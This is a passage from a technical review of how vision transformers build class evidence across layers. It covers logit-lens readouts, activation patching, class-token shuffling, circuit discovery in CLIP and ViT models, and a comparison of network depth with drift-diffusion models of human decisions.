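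The contributions then add up to the model's real output, but removing one no longer changes the output by exactly that contribution. Suppose the example network rescales its final state to length one. With the original length of 3.04 held fixed, attention in block 3 contributes 0.36/3.04, or about 0.12, to the margin. Removing that attention output leaves the state (1.5, 0.6), which has length 1.62. Rescaling by this new length lowers the margin from 0.10 to −0.04, a drop of about 0.14.

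The error can be much larger in real models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that fixed-divisor estimates for GPT-2's attention heads were off by about half the true effect on average. But *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that recomputing the normalisation changed only the size of the effects, so the fixed-divisor method may still identify the influential parts of a network even when it misjudges their strength.

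A layer can also get credit for an output that changes nothing. Adding (0.6, 0.1) to the final state (3, 0.5) raises the raw margin by 0.06, but only by making the state 20 per cent longer, which normalisation undoes. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, addressed this in VideoMamba, a video classifier that uses recurrent scans instead of attention but, like a transformer, adds each block's output to a running vector. The component of the class direction that responded only to length was 32 to 44 per cent as large as the whole. They removed it and averaged the logit's sensitivity over the full step from the state before a block to the state after it. A single measurement at the final state would not have been enough, because the median block moved the state by 24 per cent of its length and the first block by 97 per cent.

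### Effects that pass through later layers

Block 2 contributes only 0.02 to the margin in the table. But suppose block 3 adds its vector only if the state contains block 2's output. Without block 2, the state would then stay at (0.5, 0.6), and the margin would favor wolf by 0.26. Removing block 2 would therefore lower the final margin by 0.56. This drop is block 2's total effect, and all but 0.02 of it is indirect, meaning it passes through a later layer.

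Later layers can also partly offset a change. *The Hydra Effect* describes this as self-repair, which occurs in a language model when researchers switch off one of its layers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) measured the direct and total effects of the 45 components with the largest direct effects in the language model Chinchilla. The total effects followed the direct ones only loosely, and were much smaller than the direct ones for the top two components.

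Direct contributions are especially likely to understate the role of MLP layers in a class-token model. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) stresses that only attention can move information between tokens. If an MLP layer detects a dog's ear in an image token, an attention layer has to carry that evidence to the class token, and the split then attributes the evidence entirely to the attention layer.

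### Attention and MLP updates in seven classifiers

Vilas and colleagues compared attention and MLP layers in their seven models using the class similarity change rate, which is the share of tokens for which the correct class has a higher logit at a layer's output than at its input. They measured it for both image tokens and class tokens. In attention layers, the rate was above chance for at least part of the network, generally by more for the class token. In MLP layers, it peaked around the penultimate block and was otherwise below chance. The averaging model did not have this peak.

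Most MLP layers score below chance, but they may still raise the correct class's logit. Taken literally, the formula compares the layer's input with its output before the model adds that output to the running vector. In the worked example, the MLP layer of block 3 receives (2.7, 0.7), which scores 2.70 on dog, and its output scores 0.30. The token would count as a failure even though the layer raises dog's logit and its lead over wolf. A layer whose updates are small relative to the running vector would nearly always fail this test.

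The study also compared the top class of the running vector after each block with the top class of the attention output, the MLP output and the earlier state. In early blocks, the running vector's top class mostly matched none of them. The position of the class rows alone can cause this, since wolf can score highest on the sum of an output whose top class is dog and one whose top class is cat. In later blocks, the running vector's top class matched that of individual layers more often. Agreement with attention peaked in the last block, and agreement with the MLP layer peaked in block 11 of the 12-block ViT-B/32.

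The MLP peak probably comes one block early because, in a class-token model, the last MLP layer updates the image tokens too late to affect the answer. In the averaging model, these updates do affect the answer, and the MLP layer's influence on the running vector was greatest in the last block. This fits the explanation well, although the study includes only one averaging model.

Vilas and colleagues also treat each layer as a store of paired vectors. In an MLP layer, each hidden entry pairs a key, which is the input pattern that activates it, with a value, which is the vector it adds to the state. Multiplying a value by the class rows shows which classes it favours. One value in MLP layer 11 of ViT-B/32 favours racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. One in ViT-B/16 favours guinea pig, beaver, hare and hamster, but also catamaran.

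For each class, Vilas and colleagues looked for the value in each layer that was most closely aligned with the class row. In deep blocks, both attention and MLP layers had closer matches than a network with random weights, and MLP layers had the closest. This is why they describe MLP updates as stronger. An MLP layer in the Base models has four times as many values as an attention layer, but among random vectors this would raise the expected best cosine similarity only from about 0.11 to 0.13.

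The key-value agreement rate measures whether these pairs favour the correct class on actual images. It is the share of tokens for which the five most active keys lead to values with the correct class among their top five. In early blocks, attention layers had higher rates than MLP layers. MLP rates peaked near the penultimate block, and attention rates peaked in the last blocks, where they were generally higher than MLP rates. Attention updates therefore favour the correct class earlier and in more tokens than MLP updates, although they match the class rows less closely.

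In the penultimate MLP layers of every model except the averaging one, agreement was higher on correctly classified images. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the mechanism affects performance. However, agreement would also be lower on misclassified images if the mechanism were working normally but favouring the wrong class. Measuring agreement with the predicted class could distinguish these cases. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the averaging model, which made little use of such pairs, spreads each class over many values.

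Results from image tokens may not carry over to other classifiers, because the class rows do not suit all of them equally well. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) measured how often the image tokens on an object scored higher on its class, on average, than the background tokens. They did so in 97.5 to 98.6 per cent of images for ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and MIIL, but in 1.4 per cent for the small DeiT and 6.4 per cent for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a different optimisation method. Almost all the classifiers were over 88 per cent accurate, so the reversed pattern did not prevent good performance.

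Attention can make such a pattern harmless. Each head multiplies a token by the head's own matrices before adding the result to the class token, and those matrices can turn a low dog score into a high one. An MLP layer in the small DeiT could therefore lower the dog score of the image tokens that show a dog and still help the model recognise it.

### Late attention layers in CLIP

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its final vector with the vectors of captions such as "An image of a dog", which take the place of the rows in a class matrix. Gandelsman and colleagues split the image vector into direct contributions and replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Later layers still received the original states, so the replacement did not change indirect effects.

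Replacing the contributions of all MLP layers at once lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points in three CLIP models (from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent in ViT-L/14). Replacing those of all attention layers before the last four also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four as well caused a large drop.

This test detects only contributions that vary between images. If a layer added the same vector to every photograph, replacing its output with the average would change nothing, even if that vector strongly favoured the class "dog". *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that the direct contributions of CLIP's MLP layers are close to constant across images.

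This later study also measured what the MLP layers of a ViT-B/32 contribute through attention, by following each neuron's output on every token through the later attention heads to the class token. Replacing these second-order contributions with averages hurt performance most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Some of the evidence credited to late attention therefore comes from the MLP layers shortly before it.

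For layer 9, the replacement reduced accuracy to 29.6 per cent. Accuracy was 52.3 per cent when Gandelsman and colleagues instead averaged the neurons' outputs and let the later layers respond. They attribute the difference to self-repair. A single neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

Some late attention heads specialise in particular properties. The 2023 study found the captions that best accounted for the variation in each head's output. In ViT-L/14, one head's captions describe shapes, such as a semicircular arch and an isosceles triangle, while other heads' captions describe colours or the number of objects. Many heads have no clear role. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) used the same split to audit all 384 heads of a CLIP ViT-L/14.

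To test these roles, Gandelsman and colleagues used a set of photographs in which water and land backgrounds mislead the model about the type of bird. Averaging out the heads that respond to location raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group of images from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Averaging out ten random heads raised it to 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts, so some of the gain does not depend on the heads' roles. The much larger ViT-H/14 improved only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent when its location heads were averaged out.

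The same split can show which patches support a caption. Maps of these contributions classified 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best of six other methods. This seems to contradict Schaffer and colleagues, who scored the image tokens of similar CLIP models directly and found that the object scored higher than the background in only 2 to 4 per cent of images. The attention matrices could explain the reversal. Gandelsman and colleagues also subtracted the average map for all class captions, which removes any general preference for the background. Applying the same subtraction to the direct scores would show how much of the difference remains.

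### The same split in other vision transformers

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the method so that it works on other designs. They progressively replaced the layers' direct contributions with averages, working backwards from the last layer. ImageNet accuracy quickly fell to zero for CLIP and DINOv2, but for DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT it reached zero only after they had replaced more than half of the layers. The first few layers contributed little in any model.

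Replacing the outputs of all layers after a given layer with their averages leaves that layer's state plus a constant, so the procedure is close to a logit lens that also includes the average effect of the skipped layers. The DeiT result is consistent with Naseer and colleagues, who found near-zero accuracy when they applied the final classifier to the outputs of the first six of DeiT's twelve blocks.

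The four models with a gradual decline were all trained on ImageNet. DINO was trained without labels, so labels alone cannot explain the difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that these models encode useful features redundantly across layers. Replacing MaxViT's last four layers hardly affected accuracy, which supports this conclusion. In the other models, the gradual decline could also mean that each layer adds a different part of the evidence. If the layers are redundant, keeping only the late ones or only the middle ones should work almost as well as keeping both.

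### A late preference in BEiT

A component can affect the outcome even when its direct contribution looks negligible. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, found an example in BEiT, which fills in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. They generated 10,000 images of dart shapes, which look like triangles with a notch cut into one side, and hid the patches over the notch. BEiT could either restore the notch or complete the triangle, and it usually did the latter. Because the task is to predict hidden patches, the results do not show when a classifier settles on a label.

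Arnold and Gröbner applied BEiT's output matrix to the states at the hidden patches and subtracted the scores of background codes from those of filled-shape codes. The difference stayed near zero until the last layer, then shifted in favour of the filled shape and varied much more between images. No single attention or MLP layer had a large direct effect. They argue that small contributions accumulate until they suddenly push the state past a threshold.

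The late shift may partly come from the readout, because the output matrix may not suit earlier states and the formula omits normalisation. A tuned lens could show whether earlier layers already contain the preference.

The editing experiment gives stronger evidence about how the model forms the preference. One head in the first block, L0H9, made a small but consistent direct contribution in favour of the filled shape. Multiplying its output by 0.3 tended to make BEiT restore the notch. The head therefore influenced the completion much more than its direct contribution suggested, presumably because later layers respond to its output. A change in the first block can disturb every later layer, so scaling other heads in that block by the same factor would test whether the effect is specific to L0H9.

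### Visual features that class scores leave out

Takatsuki and colleagues developed the Diffusion Steering Lens to show a head's contribution as a picture instead of a list of class scores. They used a CLIP encoder with 48 blocks whose output an image generator can turn back into a picture. To isolate one head, they moved its output for a noise image strongly towards its output for the real photograph. They then replaced all later attention and MLP outputs with those from the noise image, so that only the head's direct contribution reached the generator.

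To test the pictures, they placed objects such as a flower over ImageNet photographs and asked a vision-language model which heads' pictures showed the added object. Switching off those heads one after another moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph more effectively than switching off random heads. A class score for the original object would not show which heads carried the flower. The pictures should be interpreted with some caution, because the strong steering may alter what a head represents and the generator can add details that did not come from the head.

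*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds features that can contribute to a class before that class's score is high. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. The researchers labelled about 6,600 of these features by hand in three models and used gradients to estimate which earlier features support later ones. Together, these connections are called a circuit.

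For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit in a ViT-B/16 begins with features for green in layers 0 to 5, then features for round shapes in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9. A trajectory of class scores does not show these steps separately.

The circuits can also reveal misleading evidence. In the circuit for "freight car", features for containers, wheels and graffiti support the class. The researchers removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes and tested how well the model separated images of the real object from images with only the misleading feature. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model had used these features. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent.

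The small diagrams may not be complete explanations. Circuits in the ViT preserved 94.1 per cent of the class score on average, compared with 30.2 per cent for random circuits, measured relative to a model with every feature set to its median. But the 94.1 per cent is an average over circuits of many sizes, and the apple diagram has only three features per layer. The method also connects the states of successive layers directly, so it cannot show whether attention or an MLP layer combined the green and round features into a Granny Smith feature.

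## What happens when intermediate tokens are cut off, swapped or shuffled

Researchers can remove tokens, shuffle them between images or patch in states from another image to find out what the network would do if a token held something else. Direct contributions can't show this because researchers calculate them from an undisturbed run.

### Removal, shuffling and patching

The crudest method is to remove tokens. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so researchers can delete some of them, or keep them and set certain attention weights to zero so that no information passes through those connections. Removal takes away everything a token holds, not only its class evidence. If accuracy falls, the model may have lost evidence for "dog", or it may have lost something the token supplies for every image, such as a constant that later layers rely on.

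To shuffle class tokens, a researcher runs a batch of images up to some block, randomly reassigns their class tokens among the images, and runs the remaining blocks. The batch still contains the same class tokens, but nearly all of them are now paired with the image tokens of a different photograph.

Activation patching makes the exchange between two chosen images, a source and a target. The researcher saves the source's state for token $i$ after block $l$ and writes it into the target's run:

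$$x_{i,l}^{\text{target}} \leftarrow x_{i,l}^{\text{source}} .$$

Blocks $l+1$ to $L$ then run as usual. If the output moves towards the source's prediction, the state replaced at that depth affects the output. Shuffling is in effect activation patching with a random source for every image.

In the worked example, suppose block 3 takes its evidence entirely from the image tokens, so that for this photograph of a dog it adds (1.8, −0.3) whatever the class token contains. After block 2, we replace the dog's class token, (1.2, 0.8), with one from a photograph of a wolf, (1.0, 1.1). The final state becomes (2.8, 0.8) instead of (3, 0.5). Dog still wins, by 2.80 to 2.72, but its margin falls from 0.30 to 0.08, an effect we would miss if we recorded only the predicted class.

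The model still answers "dog" because the patch did not touch the image tokens, which still hold evidence for dog. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found a real case of this in language models that take images as well as text. Replacing only the last token, as is usual in language model research, left 90 to 98 per cent of the outputs unchanged. Replacing the whole sequence had a much larger effect. The image tokens accounted for 97 to 101 per cent of that effect in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, but only 70 per cent in Qwen2-VL. A patch that does not change the output is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information, unless the researcher has also replaced the other tokens that hold it.

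### States the model never meets

A patch that changes the answer can also mislead, because it may put the network into a state that no image would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple geometric argument to show how easily this happens. Suppose that all natural states have two entries and lie within distance 1 of the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the region, at a distance of 1.41. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention, and each produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ among themselves.

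Replacing a dog's whole class token with a wolf's gives the later blocks a combination of tokens that no photograph produces. A photograph did produce the wolf's class token, but the later blocks process all the tokens together. If we think of a ViT-B's tokens as one long list of numbers, the swap replaces 768 entries and keeps the rest, as in the two-entry example.

Grant and colleagues call this divergence harmless if the later layers respond as they would to a natural state, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive. In the second case, the output may change just as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the model never uses on real images. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) deliberately adds such pathways to real models. They do nothing on ordinary inputs, so the researchers know which interventions go wrong and can score methods for detecting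 them. The paper also cites a finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched states. This is a reason to choose a source image that differs as little as possible from the target.

In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, even a clean intervention result supports only the claim that changing a state changes the output under the conditions tested. It does not show that the state is the only route to the answer, or that the effect would appear on other kinds of input.

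### Cutting attention between image tokens

Vilas and colleagues tested where image tokens get their class evidence by setting all attention weights between different image tokens in ViT-B/32 to zero. The share of last-block image tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73 to 0.12 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

They then restored those links and cut the ones between the image tokens and the class token. The share did not change, so the image tokens build up their evidence for the correct class by exchanging information with one another rather than merely copying it from the class token.

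Neither experiment measures the effect on the model's own answer, because image tokens in the last block can't influence it. The first cut is also severe, since a token that kept only the attention weight on itself might receive a small fraction of its usual update at every block. Later layers would then be processing states far from any that occurred in training. The collapse therefore shows that this network depends on communication between patches, but it could happen even if each patch contained a fair amount of class information on its own.

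In a less disruptive experiment, Vilas and colleagues used the object outlines to delete either the object tokens or the background tokens from the input. They left attention among the remaining tokens intact and checked those tokens.

| Remaining tokens | Correct class first, all tokens present (%) | Correct class first, other group removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91 | 44.70 |
| Surroundings | 56.24 | 38.68 |

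Object tokens lost more than a third of their success without the surroundings. More surprisingly, the surrounding tokens kept about two thirds of theirs without the object, falling from 56.24 to 38.68 per cent. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the class rows have come to include the typical context of a class, one of their two explanations for high scores in the background. The drop is consistent with their other explanation, that attention copies evidence out of the object.

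The surviving 38.68 per cent may overstate what the background contributes. ViT-B/32 divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into only 49 patches, so some patches counted as background could easily include the edge of the object. The remaining tokens also keep their position vectors, so the missing positions roughly outline the removed animal. The figure may also understate the background's contribution, because shortening the sequence may itself do some damage. Deleting the same number of tokens at random would show how much.

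### Networks trained with little or no attention

A network trained without attention gives a better idea of what separate patches can contribute. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* trained small vision transformers, with 12 blocks and three heads per block, on 100 ImageNet classes. The standard version classified 78.2 per cent of validation images correctly, and a version without attention layers still reached 69.2 per cent.

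In that version, each patch passes through the MLP layers alone, and the model averages the results before classifying. The study uses $1/\sum_c p_c^2$ to count the classes that the patches favour, where $p_c$ is the fraction of patches whose top class is $c$. For example, two classes with half the patches each give a value of 2. Without attention, the value was often above 50 for a single photograph. The average still gives the right class more than two times in three, presumably because the patches' errors partly cancel.

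The 69.2 per cent and the 0.12 per cent in ViT-B/32 measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Vilas and colleagues counted single tokens that rank the correct class first among 1,000 classes, whereas 69.2 per cent is the accuracy of all the patches together on 100 classes. More importantly, ViT-B/32 lost its attention after training, while the other network was trained without it. Training without attention forces a model to extract what it can from each patch. A standard network doesn't have to, because it can get information from other patches in later layers. Removing attention from a trained network therefore shows what that network relies on, but little about how much class evidence a patch could supply.

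The study also trained models between the two extremes by limiting how much information attention could send. Every head sent its output through a noisy channel, and the training loss penalized the amount of information sent. About one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and about one nat per patch added roughly 2 more. Under the strongest penalty, only one of the 36 heads, in the last block, sent a noticeable amount of information. It seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. To check this, the researcher pasted copies of a patch into 4, 16 or 64 other places in the image, and the head's output shifted further with each increase. Attention therefore supplies some information about the rest of the image that helps interpret a patch but is not yet evidence for a particular class.

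Limiting the range of attention during training also lowers accuracy, and the drop is larger when more layers are limited. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) trained versions of ViT-Small in which some or all layers let tokens attend only within small windows. ImageNet accuracy was 72.3 per cent with no windows, 71.7 per cent with windows in four layers and 63.9 per cent with windows in every layer.

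### Finding the tokens that matter

If the model relies on the tokens with high class scores, deleting those tokens should hurt performance most. Vilas and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/32 using scores based on the final classifier and scores based on linear probes. They report that only the scores based on the final classifier predicted which tokens mattered.

For the first test, they applied the final classifier to the class token after each block and calculated its loss on the correct class. They then calculated how much this loss would fall if the class token attended slightly more to a given image token. Adding up these values over blocks and heads gave each image token an importance score. Removing tokens from least to most important maintained or raised accuracy until 60 per cent were gone. The area under the accuracy curve was 83.63 per cent for this order and 41.28 per cent when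 the most important tokens were removed first. Chefer and colleagues' established method for explaining transformers did slightly better on both, with 84.54 and 39.29 per cent.

The second test used a separate probe for every token position and layer, trained with ten images per class, and ranked the tokens by how highly the probe placed the correct class. In some inner layers, the probes classified more accurately than the final classifier. But the probes' scores did not significantly predict how much the model's accuracy depended on a token.

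This is good evidence that decodable information can be irrelevant to the answer, but it doesn't compare the two readouts well because the scores differ in more than the classifier. The importance score depends partly on how a change in attention would affect the class token, while the probe score depends only on what the image token contains. A fairer test would rank tokens by their plain logit-lens scores, or calculate the same attention-based score with a probe in place of the final classifier.

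Plain lens scores might well also fail to identify the patches that classification depends on. Shi and colleagues ranked the patches of a ViT-B/16 by how similar their final states were to the class token. In a correctly classified image, the class token should score high on the correct class, so the patches most similar to it probably do too. Masking up to 70 per cent of the patches in the input image, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly. Masking the least similar patches caused a steep drop in accuracy.

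Most of the high-scoring patches were background. Shi and colleagues propose that attention spreads evidence from the object into the background, which then comes to resemble the class token. If so, the final states show where the evidence ended up, and its source can be found by masking the input. Vilas and colleagues found the reverse pattern in ViT-B/32, where object tokens scored higher than their surroundings. Shi and colleagues trained their model on ImageNet alone. Schaffer and colleagues found object tokens ahead in some classifiers and behind in others, which suggests that neither pattern holds for vision transformers in general.

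### Shuffling class tokens across photographs

*Lab Note* examines the same question for the class token at each depth. In the five pretrained models whose probe curves appear above, it shuffled class tokens among 128 photographs at a time after a chosen layer and measured the accuracy of the final answers. In all five models, shuffling affected accuracy only in the last few layers, although probes could decode the label from the class token well before then.

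Some of these models don't classify from the class token alone, which could make them look more robust than they are. The other sources were therefore switched off where possible: the distillation token in DeiT and the average of the image tokens in DINOv2. This lowered DINOv2's accuracy by a roughly constant amount but affected DeiT only for late shuffles. With these controls, shuffling at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance in every model except CLIP, as expected if the answer depends on the class token. Shuffling never had much effect on this version of CLIP, which classifies from the image tokens.

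Each shuffled run combines the class token from one photograph with the image tokens from another. When the shuffle happens before the last layers, the image tokens determine the prediction. *Lab Note* concludes that the network never uses the label information in early class tokens. It describes the model as producing image tokens that can separate the classes regardless of which class token they are paired with.

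### Unused or replaceable?

The shuffles don't establish that the early evidence is unused. In the patched worked example, the class token reached the final state and reduced dog's margin by 0.22, but the answer stayed the same because the image tokens supplied more evidence afterwards. *Lab Note* reports accuracy, which would not show such an effect. A real network could also respond to the conflict. For example, late heads could write more strongly when the class token lacks what it usually contains, as in the self-repair seen in language models.

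The same researcher then tested how quickly the class token recovers from shuffling, using a ViT-B/16, smaller images from 200 classes, and probes fitted to undisturbed class tokens at every layer. Shuffling at a layer reduced that layer's probe accuracy to nearly chance. Earlier shuffles hardly affected probes in the last layers, even when the shuffle was in the layer just before. The middle layers recovered less well, and shuffles several layers back still reduced their accuracy.

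So the class tokens in the middle of the network partly depend on earlier ones. But the attention and MLP layers may not have processed the early evidence, because after a shuffle the other photograph's class information stays in the running vector and can by itself cause the next probe to misclassify the image. The recovery in the last layers is easier to interpret, because only the image tokens could have supplied the correct label that returns to the class token.

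A second experiment tested directly whether the image tokens supply class evidence in the last four layers of DINOv2. The researcher replaced the class token entering a layer with one drawn at random from a learned distribution, so it contained nothing about the photograph. They then ran that single layer and trained a small network to read the label from the result. In the first two of these layers, the random tokens gave substantially higher accuracy than the model's own class tokens. In the last two, the model's own tokens did as well or better. Keeping the original class token in the sequence beside the random one didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the image tokens already contained any useful information it could add. The training was not carefully tuned and the results changed with the starting weights, so the exact layer at which the model's own tokens catch up is uncertain.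 Because the random tokens and their readout were added for the experiment, it shows that the label is available in the image tokens, but not that DINOv2 normally retrieves it this way.

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports consistent results from probes on another model, a CLIP ViT-L/14. In the middle layers, ordinary image tokens gave better classification on average than the class token, which did better only in the final layers.

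Vision transformers can work without a class token in their early layers. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) trained networks that add the class token at different depths, and performance was best when it entered two layers before the output. The paper suggests that an earlier class token disturbs attention among the patches. In the last layers, nothing flows from the class token back to the image tokens, because the paper assumes that copying it there has no benefit. This agrees with Vilas and colleagues' finding that image tokens did equally well when cut off from the class token. But a network trained with a class token in every layer may still use it, just as ViT-B/32 needed the attention that other networks can learn to do without.

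The evidence better supports calling the early class token's content "replaceable" than "unused". The image tokens also carry the label, and late layers can restore it. We don't yet know whether the network also uses the early class token in normal operation. Measuring margins in the shuffled runs would be an easy first step, since a small but consistent shift towards the other photograph's class would show that some early evidence reaches the output. A harder test would stop the class token from attending to image tokens in the later blocks and measure how much of the answer its early content can support alone, although this would again put the network in a state that does not occur in normal operation.

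### A network that counts shapes

Huang and Chang tested their counting model on pairs of images that differ in one known way. The images contain up to ten squares and rectangles, and each shape fills whole patches exactly. In a typical pair, one image has a square and a rectangle, and the other has only the square, in the same place. They swapped states between the model's runs on the two images and recorded the logit of "2" minus the logit of "1" for each layer where they made the swap.

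| State exchanged | Where it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Patches with the rectangle, or the same patches left empty | Early layers |
| Patch with the square that both images share | Middle layers |
| Class token | Final layers |

Inserting the tokens at an early layer has almost the same effect as drawing the rectangle into the picture by hand. Attention has not yet moved much information between tokens, so each one holds little besides the appearance of its own patch.

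The effect of the shared square is more informative because the square looks identical in both images, so any difference between its two states must come from information that attention has brought in from other tokens. In the middle layers, moving its state from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2. In these same layers, probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens but with over 90 per cent accuracy from the class token.

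The mismatch for the shared square may arise partly because the probe's task is harder than the patch's. The probe has to identify the exact count out of ten, while the patch only has to raise the answer from 1 to 2. A token that indicated that other shapes exist, but not how many, would be enough for the patch but not for the probe. Huang and Chang's results on images with more shapes suggest this. When they took the rectangle's state from an image with three shapes and put it into one with the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 in some middle layers but never to 3. A state from a four-shape image also raised it only to 2. A probe trained only to distinguish one shape from two would be a closer comparison to the patch.

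The mismatch for the class token doesn't have this problem, and it agrees with the shuffles on photographs.

The researchers checked 20 image pairs with various counts and found the same general pattern. These results all come from one checkpoint of one network, trained for 250 passes on 1,000 artificial images until it made no mistakes. Counting also requires combining evidence from separate places, whereas one patch of striped fur may be nearly enough to identify a zebra. Counting might therefore require attention to move information into the shared tokens in a way that classifying photographs does not.

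### Patching on photographs

Photographs don't come in such pairs, because an object covers many patches and one can't simply leave them blank. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) pairs ImageNet photographs with copies in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. The two versions share their surroundings and both look like ordinary pictures, which reduces the risk of putting the model into unnatural states.

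Żukowska and colleagues patched connections instead of tokens. Because the running vector is a sum, one can change what one later layer receives from one earlier head or MLP layer and leave the rest alone. Starting with all connections intact, they replaced each in turn with its value from the picture without the object, and kept the replacement if the logit of the correct class barely fell. They repeated this for each ImageNet class, using 128 photographs that the model classified correctly. The connections that still carry their original values form the circuit for that class.

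In a ViT-B trained on labelled images, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections classified photographs of their target class almost perfectly. The best competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. However, the score covers only photographs of the target class, so a corgi circuit that answered "corgi" for every picture would score perfectly. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by showing that merged circuits for two classes can tell those classes apart without further training.

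Replaceable information also complicated the search. Circuits for the same class, found from different samples of photographs, had a Jaccard similarity (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) of 0.6 to 0.8. Circuits of equal size would therefore share 75 to 89 per cent of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model. If two connections carry the same evidence, the search can discard whichever it tests first but must then keep the other, and small differences between samples may decide which one is kept. The model may therefore use a connection that is missing from a circuit. Some of the variation could also be sampling noise, since each sample had 128 images.

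The circuits show which connections are enough to produce an answer, but not when the class token takes over from the image tokens, because the researchers did not swap class tokens block by block. In one experiment that does bear on early layers, they wrote a misleading word across photographs, which made an OpenCLIP model choose the class named by the word in 39.1 per cent of cases. They then found the circuit that responds to the text and removed from its outputs the direction that distinguishes pictures with the word from those without it. After this change, the model chose the word's class in only 2.8 per cent of cases, while its accuracy on normal photographs fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent.

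The change also reduced the attack's success when it was restricted to early layers, while changing random circuits of the same size did not. The model therefore uses some early evidence about the word. The intervention altered the outputs patch by patch, so this evidence may have passed through the image tokens, as it seems to in the shuffled models, without depending on the early class token.

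## Whether depth resembles accumulating evidence over time

A margin that rises from block to block closely resembles the accumulated evidence in the drift-diffusion model, a psychological model of how people make quick choices. In that model, a person collects noisy samples of evidence, adds them up and answers when the total reaches a bound. If a vision transformer worked similarly, its blocks would correspond to moments in time, and images whose classification settles in later blocks would tend to be those that people take longer to recognise.

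### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose a person has to decide whether a photograph shows a dog or a wolf. Let $x$ be the evidence for dog minus the evidence for wolf. It starts at zero, and over each short time step $dt$ it changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW .$$

The drift $v$ is the average rate at which evidence arrives. It is large for clear pictures and small for confusing ones. The term $dW$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $dt$, and $s$ sets its strength. The person answers "dog" when $x$ reaches $a$ and "wolf" when it reaches $-a$. The response time is the time $x$ takes to reach either bound plus the time needed to see the picture and press a button.

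If the photograph shows a dog, so that $v$ is positive, the model gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right).$$

With $s = 1$, for example:

| Drift | Bound | Correct answers (%) | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 98 | 1.93 |

A harder picture makes answers slower and less accurate, while a higher bound makes them slower but more accurate. The same few parameters must therefore account for both choices and response times. Because of the noise, a person may also answer differently, or at a different speed, when shown the same picture again.

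### Comparison with a forward pass

In a forward pass, which is one run of an image through the network, the class token's running vector is a sum, like $x$. The margin between two classes is also a sum if we hold the normalisation fixed. Most of the other features differ.

A standard vision transformer classifies without noise, so running the same photograph twice gives the same trajectory. The problem for the comparison with accumulating evidence is this lack of noise rather than the fixed image, since people can accumulate evidence from a still picture if their own processing is noisy. We could instead treat differences between photographs as the network's noise. Suppose each block added an independent, normally distributed sample that favoured the correct class for 69 per cent of photographs. The sum would then favour the correct class for 84 per cent of photographs after four blocks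 and 93 per cent after nine.

Real blocks are unlikely to be independent in the way that samples are in the drift-diffusion model, where the next sample does not depend on the total so far. Each block computes its update from the current state, and training adjusts all the blocks together, so a late block can learn to correct earlier ones. Each block also has its own weights, whereas drift and noise stay constant in the basic drift-diffusion model.

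The network also has no stopping rule. Every image passes through every block, including those after its commitment depth, which researchers can work out afterwards.

Attention is the best argument for comparing depth to accumulating evidence over time, because each block can bring the class token new information from the image tokens. The class token therefore receives evidence in steps, but the network as a whole does not, since the image tokens contain the entire picture from the start.

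### Why a rising margin is not enough

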